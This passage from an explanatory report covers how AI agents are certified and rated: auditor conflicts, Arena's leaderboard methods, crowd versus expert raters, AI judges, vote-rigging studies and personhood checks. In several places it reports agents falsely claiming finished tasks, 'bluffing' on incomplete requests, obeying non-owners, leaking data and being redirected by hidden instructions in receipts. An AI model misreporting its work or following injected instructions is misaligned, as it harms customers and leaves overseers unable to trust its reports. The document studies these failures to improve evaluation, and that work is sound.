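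Accounting firms also review one another's work. According to the compliance firm CertPro, new AICPA guidance encourages these reviewers to examine several SOC 2 audits at firms that do many of them, and to check whether the auditors used their own judgement or relied too much on templates. That addresses the "fast and easy" problem, at least for SOC 2.

The partnership seems to have changed less for AIUC-1. On 4 November, about two weeks after the news of the partnership, Sensiba (2026) announced its full accreditation as an AIUC-1 assessor and still named AIUC as the accrediting body. Before approving Sensiba, AIUC had watched it audit Cresta, a customer-service AI company. So AIUC was still deciding who could audit against its own standard, although the AICPA could take on a larger role later.

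Adding SOC 2 doesn't solve the payment problem, since companies choose their own SOC 2 auditors too. The AICPA isn't entirely neutral either, because its members earn money from audits. Its involvement should make buyers more confident that the accountants follow professional rules, but it gives them little new reason to trust AIUC's tests.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it changes | Main weakness |
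|---|---|---|
| Assigned auditors | The maker can't shop for a lenient firm | Someone needs the power to make the assignments |
| Pooled fees | The auditor's pay doesn't depend on pleasing the maker | Auditors may do as little as possible unless someone repeats their checks |
| Outside accreditation | A separate body checks that auditors are competent and impartial | The maker still chooses and pays |
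| Liability | An auditor pays for careless work | Buyers have to prove that the auditor was careless |
| Uncommissioned ratings | The maker has no say in whether it is rated | The rater needs another source of money |

The strongest evidence is for assigning certifiers and paying them from pooled fees, but only as part of a package with repeat checks. Repeat checks should be easier for agents than for factories, because pollution changes from day to day, while a second tester can run the same version of an agent on the same tasks and look for differences too large to be chance.

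The cost seems manageable. If 200 makers each paid $25,000 into a pool, the pool would hold $5 million. Auditing one agent from each maker at $20,000 per audit would cost $4 million, and repeating one in five audits would cost another $800,000. That would leave $200,000 to run the scheme. The repeat audits would add only $4,000 per maker and would give buyers better reason to believe the certificate.

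Accreditation is easier to introduce but probably weaker on its own. An auditor knows when the accrediting body is watching, as Sensiba did, and will presumably work more carefully then. In Gujarat, the possibility of losing certification didn't stop auditors from filing false reports. Unannounced repeats of finished audits would be a better test of how an auditor normally works.

Liability could give auditors a reason to be strict if the damages were large enough. An auditor facing a 5% chance of paying $1 million would have an expected cost of $50,000, twice the $25,000 above which leniency stopped being profitable in the earlier example. But AIUC-1's requirements set no numerical pass mark, so a shop might struggle to prove that the auditor should have failed the agent. A small shop that lost a few thousand dollars might not sue at all.

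When nobody commissions a rating, the rater doesn't need to please the agent's maker. Makers also can't opt out, which avoids the self-selection that made web trust seals misleading. One example is the security ranking that Adversa AI published in June 2026 and described as the largest independent assessment of its kind. The company also released its scoring framework as open source, which should help others examine the method.

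Adversa AI has a different conflict of interest, because it sells security services. Alarming results could bring it customers, and a company with a poor rating might hire it to fix the problems. An outside rater may also lack the private logs and settings that a maker would show its auditor. Outside ratings are most useful as a check on the certificates that makers pay for. If a certified agent ranks badly with a rater the maker didn't pay, the shop should ask both the certifier and the rater to explain the difference.

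Buyers of AI agents could fund ratings through subscriptions, as investors do for some credit ratings. But results spread quickly, so many buyers would wait for someone else to pay. A public body or a charity could pay instead, but it would have to keep paying as agents change.

Assigning auditors also requires the backing of someone whom makers can't easily ignore. In Gujarat, that was the regulator. For agents, a group of large buyers or insurers could refuse to recognise a certificate unless an independent body had chosen the auditor. Without that support, a voluntary scheme would probably lose its customers to a certifier that let them choose their own auditor.

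Legislators could require it instead. A shop assessing a state bill on AI audits, such as California's AB 1405 and SB 813 or Illinois' SB 315, should check whether it covers ordinary agents like the shop's own or only the developers of the most advanced models. The shop should also check whether the bill changes who chooses and pays the auditor, because the Gujarat auditors filed false reports even though they were already registered, qualified and subject to penalties.

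## Should the public or experts do the rating?

A shop with a refund agent could ask its customers whether the agent helped them, or it could hire an expert in payment fraud and consumer law to read the logs. Customers know whether the agent was easy to deal with and whether the money arrived, but they can't see whether it opened another customer's order along the way.

### Ranking by paired votes

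The best-known public ratings of AI come from Arena, a company formerly called LMArena. A visitor types a request, gets answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. By June 2026, Arena had more than 10 million monthly users and had collected over 82 million votes.

To turn votes into a ranking, Arena and similar sites use the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each competitor *i* a strength *sᵢ* and assumes that *i* beats *j* with probability *sᵢ*/(*sᵢ* + *sⱼ*). A program then finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most likely. (Arena publishes its code for this.) Most sites convert the strengths to the Elo scale from chess, on which only the gap between two ratings matters:

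P(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(*Rᵢ* − *Rⱼ*)/400))

Suppose one refund agent has a rating of 1,250 and another has 1,200. The higher-rated agent's chance of winning a comparison is 1/(1 + 10^(−50/400)), or about 57%, so voters would prefer the lower-rated agent in about 43 of 100 comparisons. An agent with a 100-point lead would win 64% of comparisons, and one with a 400-point lead would win 91%.

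Factory's *Agent Arena* applies the method to whole coding agents. People compared two agents' finished work on the same task and voted for the one they preferred. In December 2025, Droid led with 1,330 points, followed by OpenAI's Codex with 1,301, while Gemini CLI came last with 937. By the formula, voters would choose Droid over Codex about 54% of the time and over Gemini CLI about 91% of the time. Factory makes Droid, so a buyer should check whether an independent comparison gives the same result.

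Small leads take many votes to establish. With a true lead of 50 points, it takes roughly 190 votes between the two agents before a 95% confidence interval is expected to exclude a tie. With a lead of 10 points, which means winning 51.4% of the time, it takes about 4,600.

The model also gives each agent a single strength, although some voters may want short answers and others long ones. Known biases are easier to handle. In May 2026, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, voters in one new type of comparison favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had answered earlier in the conversation. Arena added a term for each bias to the formula, so a model no longer gets credit for its position on the screen.

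### How Agent Arena works without votes

Few people would work through the same two-hour job with two agents in order to compare them. Agent Arena, which Arena launched in June 2026 and which has no connection with Factory's page of the same name, gives each user one agent and looks for signs of how well the session went. Arena started with five signals:

- **Confirmed success:** whether the user's last click on a task was "approve" or "disapprove".
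- **Praise versus complaint:** whether the user's messages contained more explicit praise than explicit complaint.
- **Steerability:** whether the agent fixed a mistake after the user corrected it.
- **Bash recovery:** how many further commands the agent needed after it made an error in Bash, a program for running typed commands.
- **Tool hallucination:** whether the agent tried to use a tool that didn't exist.

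Arena changed some of these signals within months, for good reasons. The original steerability score measured the share of mistakes an agent fixed after the user complained, so an agent that made 20 mistakes and fixed 18 would have scored 90%, while one that made two and fixed one would have scored 50%. Since 30 September, the score has also given credit for getting things right the first time. Arena made a similar change to the Bash signal in October, because an agent that made no errors had been getting no credit at all. By November, Arena had dropped tool hallucination and was using four equally weighted signals.

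To rank models, Arena picks one at random for each session and doesn't tell the user which one, as in a drug trial. If users chose their own models, they might save their hardest jobs for the strongest one, which would lower its success rate. Random assignment spreads hard jobs and demanding users about equally across the models, and hiding the model's identity keeps brand loyalty from affecting the results.

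For each signal, Arena estimates how much better the outcome is with a given model than with the average of all models. It adjusts for how often it assigned each model and gives recent sessions more weight. It then averages these effects over the signals to get its headline score, net improvement.

If three models succeed in 70%, 60% and 50% of sessions, the average is 60% and their effects are +10, 0 and −10 points. Adding a fourth model that succeeds in 80% of sessions raises the average to 65%, so the first three drop to +5, −5 and −15 even though they perform as well as before. A shop that tracks one model's score over time could easily mistake this for a decline in performance.

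Random assignment doesn't remove all bias, because users may give feedback more readily with some models than with others. Suppose model A completes 60 of 100 tasks and model B completes 70, and users of both approve half of the successes. Model A's failures are hard to spot, so users disapprove of only 4 out of 40. Model B's are obvious, and users disapprove of 12 out of 30. Among tasks with feedback, A's approval rate is 88% (30 out of 34) and B's is 74% (35 out of 47), so the worse model gets the higher score.

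The reported margins of error also assume that sessions are independent, which may not be true if a few people each run hundreds of them. Arena sometimes switches models mid-session when a response is likely to fail, which could make it harder to tell which model was responsible for the result.

So far the experiment varies only the main model, which decides which tools to call. Arena plans to test other components of the harness, but the current ranking measures how well models work in Arena's own agent, not in a shop's agent.

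By 13 August, Arena (2026) had data from 1,793,983 sessions with 49 models:

| Model and effort setting | Net improvement | Median cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (High) | +12.19% | $1.78 |
| Claude Opus 5 (Max) | +11.95% | $3.31 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (xHigh) | +10.86% | $1.38 |
| GLM 5.2 (Max) | +6.74% | $0.21 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (xHigh) | +4.28% | $0.04 |

The costs are at least as useful as the ranks. The maximum setting of Claude Opus 5 cost 86% more than the high setting and did no better. Luna was well above average at about a fortieth of the leader's price. For a shop with 10,000 refund requests a month, that saving could matter more than a few points of user approval.

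Ranks also depend on the signal. In Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) of 22 November, Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) led by 107 points overall, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Max) was slightly ahead of it on task completion. (These points don't come from paired votes, so the 57% rule needn't apply to them.)

### What a crowd is good for

Public users bring tasks that test designers would not think of. In one week, Arena recorded 160,480 agent tasks. The largest category, writing code, made up only 17.5%, followed by research, planning, and work with images and video. Users built a television schedule for sports fans and an autopilot for an underwater vehicle. An expert panel would struggle to write such a varied test, and the test would soon be out of date.

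Crowds are also cheap. If an expert charged $100 an hour and took half an hour per comparison, the 4,600 comparisons needed to establish a 10-point lead would cost $230,000. Arena's users judge responses in the course of their own work. Only they know what they wanted, so they can judge some things that experts can't. A customer can tell whether an agent's explanation of a refund policy made sense, even if it takes a lawyer to tell whether the policy is legal.

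The mathematical argument for crowds goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. Suppose an odd number *n* of raters choose between two answers, one of which is correct, and each rater is independently right with probability *p*. The chance that the majority is right is the sum of C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ over every *k* greater than *n*/2.

Adding raters makes the majority verdict more accurate if each rater is usually right, but less accurate if each is usually wrong. With 101 raters, the majority is right about 98% of the time when each rater is right 60% of the time, and about 2% of the time when each is right only 40% of the time.

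Independence is the harder condition to meet. Suppose raters judge ordinary refund conversations correctly 70% of the time. In the remaining quarter of conversations, the agent politely claims to have made a payment that it never made, and raters judge only 30% of those correctly. Each rater is right 60% of the time on average (0.75 × 70% + 0.25 × 30%). If their errors were independent, the majority of 101 raters would be right about 98% of the time. Instead, the majority is right on nearly all the ordinary conversations and wrong on nearly all the deceptive ones, so it is right about 75% of the time. A million raters would do no better, because most of them would be fooled by the same conversations.

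Weaker links between raters also reduce the information in their votes. If the correlation between any two raters' errors is ρ, then *n* votes carry about as much information as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ρ at just 0.1, 101 votes are worth about nine independent votes, and no number of votes is worth more than ten. Raters who have read the same reviews, or who share a taste for long answers, can easily have errors this correlated.

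A margin of error usually leaves this out. It shows how much a score would vary if the site collected new votes from the same sort of people, who would make the same mistakes again. (Condorcet's theorem also assumes that each vote comes from a different person, which manipulated votes violate.)

### What experts can see

In *Agents of Chaos*, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks working with agents, both normally and as attackers. In several cases, an agent reported that it had finished a task, but the researchers checked the system and found that it hadn't. They also documented agents obeying people who weren't their owners and revealing sensitive information. Eleven case studies can't show how common these failures are, but a satisfied user could have missed many of them.

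Arena sees something similar in its own sessions. Agents usually cover every part of a multi-part request, but sometimes they leave one incomplete and present the whole as finished, which Arena calls "bluffing". Customers who trust a refund agent would count such jobs as successes.

Long tasks make such errors harder to find. In about 32% of Agent Arena sessions, the last turn has at least 128,000 tokens of input, about as much text as a full-length book. Hardly any user will read that much to check the agent's steps. An expert might not read it all either, but would know which payment record or permission to look at.

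Rating an agent's security or its compliance with professional duties also requires trained judges. A customer who has a pleasant exchange with the refund agent can't tell from it whether a hidden instruction in a receipt could redirect the money. Someone asking about a tax return may be happy with advice that would breach an accountant's duties. The public can help test security in open contests to break an agent, because a program can check whether an attack worked without relying on the attacker's judgement.

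In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), 300 laypeople rated medical answers written by doctors or by an AI model. Physicians had already judged each AI answer accurate or inaccurate. The participants rated the inaccurate AI answers about the same as the doctors' answers, which is the sort of shared error that a larger crowd can't correct. They were judging single written answers, though, and people might be warier about advice for themselves.

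Experts disagree with one another as well. For *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI had experienced professionals from 44 occupations compare work by AI models with work by other professionals, without knowing which was which. Two experts agreed in about 71% of cases, and an AI judge agreed with an expert in about 66%. For *HealthBench* (2025), OpenAI worked with 262 physicians on detailed criteria for grading medical conversations. Its AI judge agreed with individual physicians about as often as they agreed with one another.

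An agreement rate of 71% implies that each expert would be right about 82% of the time if every comparison had one right answer and the experts made independent mistakes, since 0.82² + 0.18² is roughly 0.7. This is only a rough guide because graders could also declare a tie. A majority of three such experts would be right about 92% of the time. Matching a single expert would take about 21 lay raters who were each right 60% of the time and made independent errors. That may well be the cheaper choice for ordinary customer conversations, but lay raters can't replace experts when the error is hidden, however many there are.

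Training and written criteria should help experts agree. *EEFA* (Pallikala and Hariprasad, 2026) proposes that raters judge an agent's conduct from logs and records of its actions. Raters give 0, 1 or 2 points for behaviour such as asking for confirmation or reading only the data the agent needs, and write a short note on the evidence for each rating. If the evidence is insufficient, they must say so and can't infer good conduct from a successful result.

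Pallikala and Hariprasad want two trained raters to reach a Cohen's kappa of at least 0.70 when they apply the criteria to existing benchmarks. If chance would produce 50% agreement, the raters must agree 85% of the time to reach 0.70. Agreeing 71% of the time would give a kappa of only 0.42. Pallikala and Hariprasad haven't yet tested whether raters can reach the target. A certifier that relies on one expert's opinion should have a second expert repeat part of the work.

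### Style, length and confidence

People often have to judge an answer by its appearance because they can't check its content. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers even when the extra length didn't improve accuracy. People also tended to overestimate how accurate the answers were. When the wording reflected how sure the model was, they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

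Makers can take advantage of these tastes. In April 2025, Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in Arena's ranking. Arena later said Meta should have made it clearer that this version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). A buyer who downloaded the standard version would have got a different model from the one voters had liked, though optimizing for what users prefer is not cheating in itself. Makers can also use private testing to pick the version that voters like best.

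Arena has long offered a correction for style. It works like the correction for left-hand answers, by estimating how much features such as length and formatting help an answer and then removing their effect. But clear formatting can make an answer more useful, and a short, plain answer can still be wrong, so Arena began checking facts directly in July 2026.

For a random sample of comparisons, a program breaks both answers into single claims and keeps those that can be checked on the web. AI agents with search tools then estimate the probability that each claim is true. The answer with the higher average wins the factual comparison, and a wider gap counts as a clearer win. An answer that makes no checkable claims ties with one whose claims are true and beats one whose claims are false. This measure therefore doesn't penalize an answer for avoiding checkable claims, though such an answer usually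 loses votes.

Arena then fits a single set of ratings to both kinds of result by minimizing

(1 − *w*) × (misfit to votes) + *w* × (misfit to facts)

along with a small penalty that keeps the ratings stable. The default factual weight *w* is 25%. At 0%, only votes count, and at 100%, only facts do.

Arena checked more than 2 million claims from about 170,000 comparisons and found that a model's factual accuracy was only weakly related to its popularity with voters. Most of the models that voters liked best lost points as accuracy counted for more in the ratings. OpenAI's and Grok's ratings rose or stayed level, Claude's and Gemini's fell or stayed level, and those of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 fell sharply. In Arena's main text ranking, 87% of claims were true and the average answer contained five claims. If errors were independent, about half of the answers with five claims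 would contain at least one false claim (1 − 0.87⁵).

The adjustment has less effect in practice than these results suggest, because it is off by default. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* explains that readers have to turn it on under "Corrections" in the filters, so most visitors probably see the ranking without it.

The adjustment has other limits. An answer with nine trivial truths and one dangerous mistake about a drug dose could still average 90%. The checkers are AI systems that can also make mistakes. And they can't use the web to confirm that a refund agent paid a particular customer, so somebody has to look at the shop's records.

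### Using both groups

A sensible split is for experts to set minimum requirements and for users to rate the agents that meet them. OpenBlock, which makes a coding agent, says benchmarks establish "capability floors" and human preference establishes "usefulness ceilings". For the refund agent, an expert would check identity verification, the payout limit and resistance to attacks. Customers would then rate how clear and helpful it was, and their scores would determine the ranking among agents that had passed the expert's checks.

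The order matters because a single combined score would let an agent's popularity make up for its danger. A weighted average of experts' ratings alone can have the same fault. Pallikala and Hariprasad's scheme gives privacy 15% of the total, so an agent that scored 0 out of 10 on privacy and 10 on everything else would get 8.5 overall.

If experts set the minimum requirements, they may choose some that nobody needs. If they insist on three identity checks for every $5 refund, honest customers will give up. A rating service should therefore publish how many agents fail because of each requirement and let users challenge it.

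Another option is to give more weight to raters with a good record. For independent raters choosing between two answers, the best weight is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is how often the rater is right. A rater who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2, and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so one 90% rater would outvote five 60% raters but not six. A rater at 50% gets no weight, and one at 40% gets a negative weight, because the opposite of their answer is usually right.

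Someone has to measure *p*, usually by mixing in questions with known answers. It takes about 100 of these questions to distinguish a rater who is right 60% of the time from one who is guessing, so the method suits regular raters better than occasional ones. The result also applies only to the subject tested. A long record of spotting rude replies doesn't qualify someone to judge whether a payment was lawful. A service that weights raters by how often they agree with the majority would count an expert's ratings for less if that expert was the only one to notice an error.

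### AI judges that learn from people

AI judges can apply human standards to far more work than people have time to read. Arena introduced AutoEval in July 2026 to rank new models before enough human votes come in. Arena trained a reward model, a program that scores answers, on millions of votes so that it tends to give higher scores to the answers people preferred. AutoEval has a new model answer real user requests and compares its answers with those of other models. The usual ranking method then combines the reward model's simulated votes with the real votes on the other models. The process takes less than an hour.

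To test AutoEval, Arena trained a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and used it to score models released later. The resulting order closely matched the live ranking, with a rank correlation above 0.98. In head-to-head comparisons among more than 40 models, AutoEval picked the right winner over 90% of the time when the true gap was more than 10 points, and every time when it was more than 15. The live votes couldn't separate models within 5 points of each other either.

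That is a strong result, although Arena reported it itself and a high correlation is easier to get with a wide spread of models. It shows that AutoEval predicts what voters will say. If voters reward length and overlook false claims, a program that learned from them will probably do the same. Arena could calibrate the program to experts instead, but it would have far fewer judgements to learn from.

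Arena reported in September 2026 that general-purpose AI judges are biased toward their own answers, choosing them 70% more often than people do. For example, if people chose a model's answers in 40% of comparisons, the same model as judge would choose them in 68%.

Not every finding that an AI judge prefers its own answers reflects favouritism, because a judge that can't solve a problem may fail to recognize any wrong answer to it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) compared how often judges chose their own wrong answer with how often they chose another model's wrong answer. Across 37,448 queries, only 51% of the initial findings of self-preference remained statistically significant. The bias therefore seems to be real but smaller than simple comparisons suggest. Raters can avoid much of it by judging each agent with a different model from the one it is built on.

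A rating service can also use a few expert judgements to correct many AI ones. *AutoEval Done Right* (Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2024) describes how to do this without introducing bias. (This method is separate from Arena's AutoEval.) Suppose an AI judge reads 10,000 refund conversations and approves 90% of them. An expert then reads a random 300. In that sample, the AI judge approved 273 (91%) and the expert only 252 (84%), so the AI judge's approval rate was 7 percentage points too high. Subtracting 7 points from 90% gives a corrected approval rate of 83%.

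The combination is also more precise than the expert's sample alone. If the expert rejected 24 conversations that the judge approved and approved 3 that the judge rejected, the standard error falls from 2.1 points to 1.7. An expert working alone would have to read about 460 conversations instead of 300 to get the same precision. Boyeau and colleagues found similar gains, of up to 50%, in experiments with GPT-4. The gain depends on how closely the judge agrees with the expert. The correction also relies on the expert being right, and the expert could miss a hidden error in all 300 conversations.

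For a widely used refund agent, the service might run the expert checks first, collect ratings from customers afterwards, and use an AI judge to read the conversations that nobody else has time for. It should publish the results separately, because each group can answer some questions much better than others:

| Question about the agent | Users or the public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Is it clear and easy to deal with? | Yes; they are the best judges | Only by guessing what users will like |
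| Does it help with the varied tasks people bring? | Yes, if many different people take part | Partly, from a small set of tasks |
| Are its factual claims correct? | Only in subjects they know | Usually, in their own field |
| Did it finish a long task as it claimed? | Only if they can check the result | Yes, with access to logs and records |
| Did it stay within its permissions? | Only when a breach affects them visibly | Yes, with access to logs and settings |
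| Does it resist attacks? | In contests where a program checks whether attacks worked | For the types of attack they test |
| Does it meet legal or professional duties? | Rarely | Yes, preferably with more than one expert |
| Is an extra safety check worth the delay? | Yes, for delays and costs that fall on them | They can estimate the risk, but not how much users mind waiting |

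## How can a rating service tell that its raters are different human beings?

Suppose 100 accounts give the refund agent five stars in one weekend. The accounts could belong to 100 satisfied customers, a program that opened them all, one person who opened them by hand, or 100 people who each asked a chatbot what to write. So a rating service has to find out whether each rater is human, whether it is counting each person only once, and whether the judgement is the rater's own. A check for one of these can miss the others. For example, one person with 100 accounts can pass a test for humans on every account.

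When one party controls many accounts and presents them as separate people, security researchers call the accounts Sybil identities. They defeat the argument for large crowds, because 100 votes from one person express only one opinion. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, now out of date, named such attacks as a concern.

### Two studies of vote manipulation

Two studies published in January 2025 examined how someone might rig Arena's ranking. For one of them, *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang and colleagues (2025) worked with Arena's developers and ran their attack on an offline copy of the ranking, built from about 1.7 million real votes. Arena hides the models' names until the visitor has voted, so a cheat first has to work out which model wrote each answer. Huang and colleagues found that a simple program could recognize a chosen model's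 answers more than 95% of the time. They then simulated a cheat who votes for or against that model whenever it appears and skips every other comparison.

| Goal in the simulation | Votes cast | Comparisons requested |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the fifth-placed model to first | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| Raise the second-placed model to first | 696 | 45,000 |
| Push the first-placed model down to second | 557 | 35,000 |
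| Raise the lowest-ranked model by four places | 381 | 24,000 |

The fifth-placed model already had 47,703 votes, so the cheat needed to add less than 7% to that total to move it to first place. Because the site picks the models at random, the cheat had to request about 66 comparisons, on average, to cast one useful vote.

The simulation assumed that the site had no defences, but Arena already had bot detection and limits on use before the study began. Arena also told Huang and colleagues that it knew of no attempts to manipulate the ranking. The figures therefore measure how easily votes can move this kind of ranking and are not evidence that anyone has done so.

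The second study, *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025), describes a more efficient approach. The Bradley–Terry model fits all the ratings together, so a vote between two agents also shifts the standing of other agents. For instance, if a close rival loses to a third agent, the favoured agent may overtake the rival without competing. A cheat can therefore use every comparison. With 20,000 manipulated votes, the simple method raised models by an average of four places, and the wider method raised them by about ten.

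Min and colleagues report that a few hundred votes can be enough to improve a model's rank. They count every comparison the cheat requests as a vote, so their figure should be compared with the first study's 206,000, not its 3,127. The second study's main tests also used lower-ranked models, which started at around 92nd place out of 129. Huang and colleagues had found that low-ranked models usually have fewer votes and are easier to move. Neither study shows that a few hundred votes could take a model from fifth place to first.

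New agents are vulnerable to fake votes for the same reason. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) requires at least 1,000 votes before a model joins the ranking. Suppose a new agent has won 500 of 1,000 comparisons against equally rated opponents, and a cheat adds 200 false wins. Its win rate rises from 50% to 58%, a gain of about 58 Elo points. The same 200 votes would add only about 1.4 points for an agent with 50,000 votes. Arena may also show new models more often, which would let the cheat cast those votes sooner.

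### What Arena does now

At the time of the first study, Arena's defences included Cloudflare's bot protection, limits on use and a search for malicious voters. Huang and colleagues wrote that Arena was adding logins and reCAPTCHA, Google's test for telling people from programs.

Since then, Arena has described several filters that remove votes already cast. In July 2025, it strengthened a filter that limits the number of votes kept on the most repeated requests, which discards about 10% of all votes. Another filter removes conversations in which the visitor tries to get a model to reveal its name, which account for less than 4%. In September 2025, Arena began removing votes from people with statistically unusual voting patterns, and in January 2026 it said it was applying its filters more consistently. Since March 2026, only the person who wrote a request can vote on the resulting videos.

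Arena does much less to establish who is voting. Its *Terms of Use Agreement* (2026) allows one account per person and prohibits automated access, paid votes and votes that are false, excessive or in bad faith. But people can open an account with an email address, and many people have several addresses. Arena (2026) lists features that require a login, such as image and video comparisons, but the list doesn't include text comparisons. Arena also seems to have no fixed cap on votes. Its *FAQ* invites visitors to submit as many as they like, and text and coding comparisons don't count toward the daily allowance that Arena (2026) is trying out for other features. Arena does have rate limits, which are higher for visitors who log in.

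This is an understandable choice for a site with millions of users, most of whom would probably leave if they had to show a passport. Arena may also have undisclosed defences, since describing them would help people evade them. Still, a reader of the ranking has to trust that the filters catch most duplicate voters.

Logins alone would not be enough. 3D Arena, a smaller voting site, added logins to keep out bots. Its operator, dylanebert, reports in *Preventing cheating* that users then tried to skew the votes against certain models, and that some of them had to be excluded from the count.

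Neither study covers Agent Arena. A whole session with an agent takes longer than choosing between two answers, so each false judgement should take more effort to produce, at least if a person has to type.

### What a cap of 20 votes does

Huang and colleagues describe the cheat's cost with a formula:

cost = (number of accounts × price of an account) + (number of actions × cost of an action) + cost of recognizing the model

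They put the last item at $440. Without defences, the cheat needs only one account and actions are nearly free, so $440 is roughly the whole cost. A cap on votes forces the cheat to get more accounts. If each person may cast 20 votes, 3,127 votes require 157 people.

However, the effect of the cap depends heavily on whether it limits votes or comparisons shown. If it limits votes, each of the 157 accounts can request about 1,300 comparisons and vote only in the 20 that are useful. If the service instead counts votes only from the first 20 comparisons it shows each person, including any they skip, the cheat needs 206,000/20, or 10,300 people. Honest users lose very little, because they can keep using the site after those 20 comparisons.

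The prices in this table are invented, and the totals include the $440:

| Price of one identity | Cap of 20 votes (157 identities) | Cap of 20 comparisons (10,300 identities) |
|---|---|---|
| $0.10, for an email account | $456 | $1,470 |
| $1, for an account with a phone number | $597 | $10,740 |
| $20, for the help of a verified person | $3,580 | $206,440 |

When accounts are cheap, caps on votes and comparisons do little to stop an attacker, which is a particular problem for open feedback systems such as ERC-8004. Verifying that raters are different people helps, but with only a cap on votes, an attacker could still buy first place for $3,580, far less than the $26,000 ARC Prize spent on one honest test of GPT-6 Astra. Combining verification with a cap on comparisons makes the attack expensive.

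Caps on votes per person do less against the method of Min and colleagues, which makes use of every comparison. If an agent lower down the ranking could gain a place with 900 manipulated votes, a cheat would need 45 people and $1,340 under a cap of 20 votes each. A cap also offers little protection to an agent with few ratings. Fifteen people casting 20 false votes each would match the votes of 300 honest customers who voted once.

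A rating service can also raise the cost of each action. Requiring a CAPTCHA (a short puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs) for each of the 206,000 comparisons would add only $412 if a solving service charged $2 per 1,000. If the rating service made people do the comparisons themselves, at one minute each and $15 an hour, the comparisons would cost $51,500.

Huang and colleagues thought it might be more effective to ignore requests that somebody has used before. They estimated that a cheat would then have to spend about $2.20 to learn how the models answer each new request, or about $453,000 for the 206,000 comparisons. That estimate looks too high, because in the second study Min and colleagues trained a program that could usually tell 25 models apart even on requests it had not seen in training. A cheat might therefore not have to start again with each new request.

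### Checks on the rater

None of the common checks can show that a judgement is the rater's own, and they differ in how well they answer the other two questions:

| Check | Is the rater human? | Is each human counted once? |
|---|---|---|
| CAPTCHA | Weak evidence | No |
| Phone number or payment card | Weak evidence | Only if extra numbers and cards are hard to get |
| Identity document | Good evidence in person, weaker by video or photo | Yes, if the service can recognize a document it has seen before |
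| Biometric scan | Good evidence if someone supervises the scan | Yes, apart from matching errors |
| Vouching by other members | As good as the members' honesty | As good as the members' honesty |
| Behavioural detection | Catches crude programs | Catches accounts that behave alike |

CAPTCHAs take an honest rater only a few seconds and require no personal details. But according to *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024), AI systems could already solve them. Even a perfect CAPTCHA would not stop a person from coming back under another name.

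Requiring a phone number or payment card adds some expense for a cheat, while most honest raters already have one. But the check only shows that a rater has a number or card, and a business may have hundreds of either. It also shuts out people who have no card or don't want to give their number to a rating site. Adler and colleagues list both among the measures that often fall short on security, privacy or access.

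An identity document gives stronger evidence, especially if an official compares it with the person in the room. Online services usually ask for a photograph of the document and a selfie or live video instead. Adler and colleagues want standards bodies to reconsider how much confidence selfie checks deserve, because AI can now produce lifelike images and video. With documents, the service also learns who the rater is. A shop's employee may hesitate to criticize the refund agent if its maker could learn her name from a leaked database.

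Biometric systems try to recognize a person's body instead of a document. The best known for this purpose is World ID, from the company Tools for Humanity. A device called the Orb photographs a person's irises, and software turns the pictures into a code and checks that no matching code is already enrolled. The person can then prove to websites that they are enrolled without giving a name. This addresses both whether a rater is human and whether they are different from the other raters, but people have to travel to an Orb and agree to have their eyes scanned.

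Matching errors also become more common as a biometric system grows. Suppose the chance that two different people's codes match is one in a billion. With 20 million people enrolled, the system would wrongly turn away about 2% of newcomers as duplicates. A stricter standard for a match would turn away fewer honest people but let more duplicates through.

In a vouching network, existing members confirm that a newcomer is a real person who isn't already a member. This needs no documents or scans, but a fake member can vouch for other fakes. If every member may vouch for two newcomers, a single fake can grow into 255 after seven rounds, more than the 157 needed in the example above. The network can slow this by making new members wait before they vouch, or by removing members who vouched for a fake. Both rules are hard on honest people with few connections, who may struggle to find anyone to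 vouch for them.

Behavioural detection requires no extra steps from the rater. Huang and colleagues propose comparing each person's votes with what ordinary voters prefer and flagging anyone whose pattern would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. If a service tests 100,000 honest voters and the 157 accounts in the example at that threshold, it will flag about 1,000 honest people. Even if it also catches all 157, about 86% of the flagged accounts will be innocent, so the service should investigate before it bans anyone.

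A careful cheat can also imitate ordinary voters by following the published ranking in comparisons that don't matter. Huang and colleagues suggest showing people a slightly altered ranking, so that anyone who copies it can be detected. This worked in their tests, but the alterations that caught more cheats also made the ranking less accurate, which is awkward for a service meant to publish a correct one.

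Min and colleagues also tested suspending people who cast the same vote many times in a row, which removed 80% of the gain from the simplest method. Against their wider method, a test for unusual voters lost most of its power once the cheat mixed in some normal votes. They also tried discarding any vote against an agent whose ratings implied more than a 70% chance of winning, but the wider method still gained at least six places. That filter harms honest ratings too. If one agent wins 75 of 100 comparisons with another, the service would discard the other 25 and conclude that the first agent always wins.

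### How a personhood credential works

A rating service can use identity checks to confirm that its raters are different people, but it usually learns who they are in the process. A personhood credential is meant to let the service confirm this without identifying them. Under Adler and colleagues' definition, an issuer gives each eligible person at most one credential, and the holder appears on each service under a separate pseudonym that nobody can link to the holder's other pseudonyms.

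For a customer who wants to rate the refund agent, it could work like this:

1. The customer applies to an issuer, such as a state that offers a credential to everyone with a tax number. The issuer checks that she is entitled to one and hasn't received one before.
2. The issuer signs a digital credential, which she keeps on her phone.
3. When she joins the rating site, her phone sends a zero-knowledge proof. This is a calculation that convinces the site she holds a valid credential without revealing which one.
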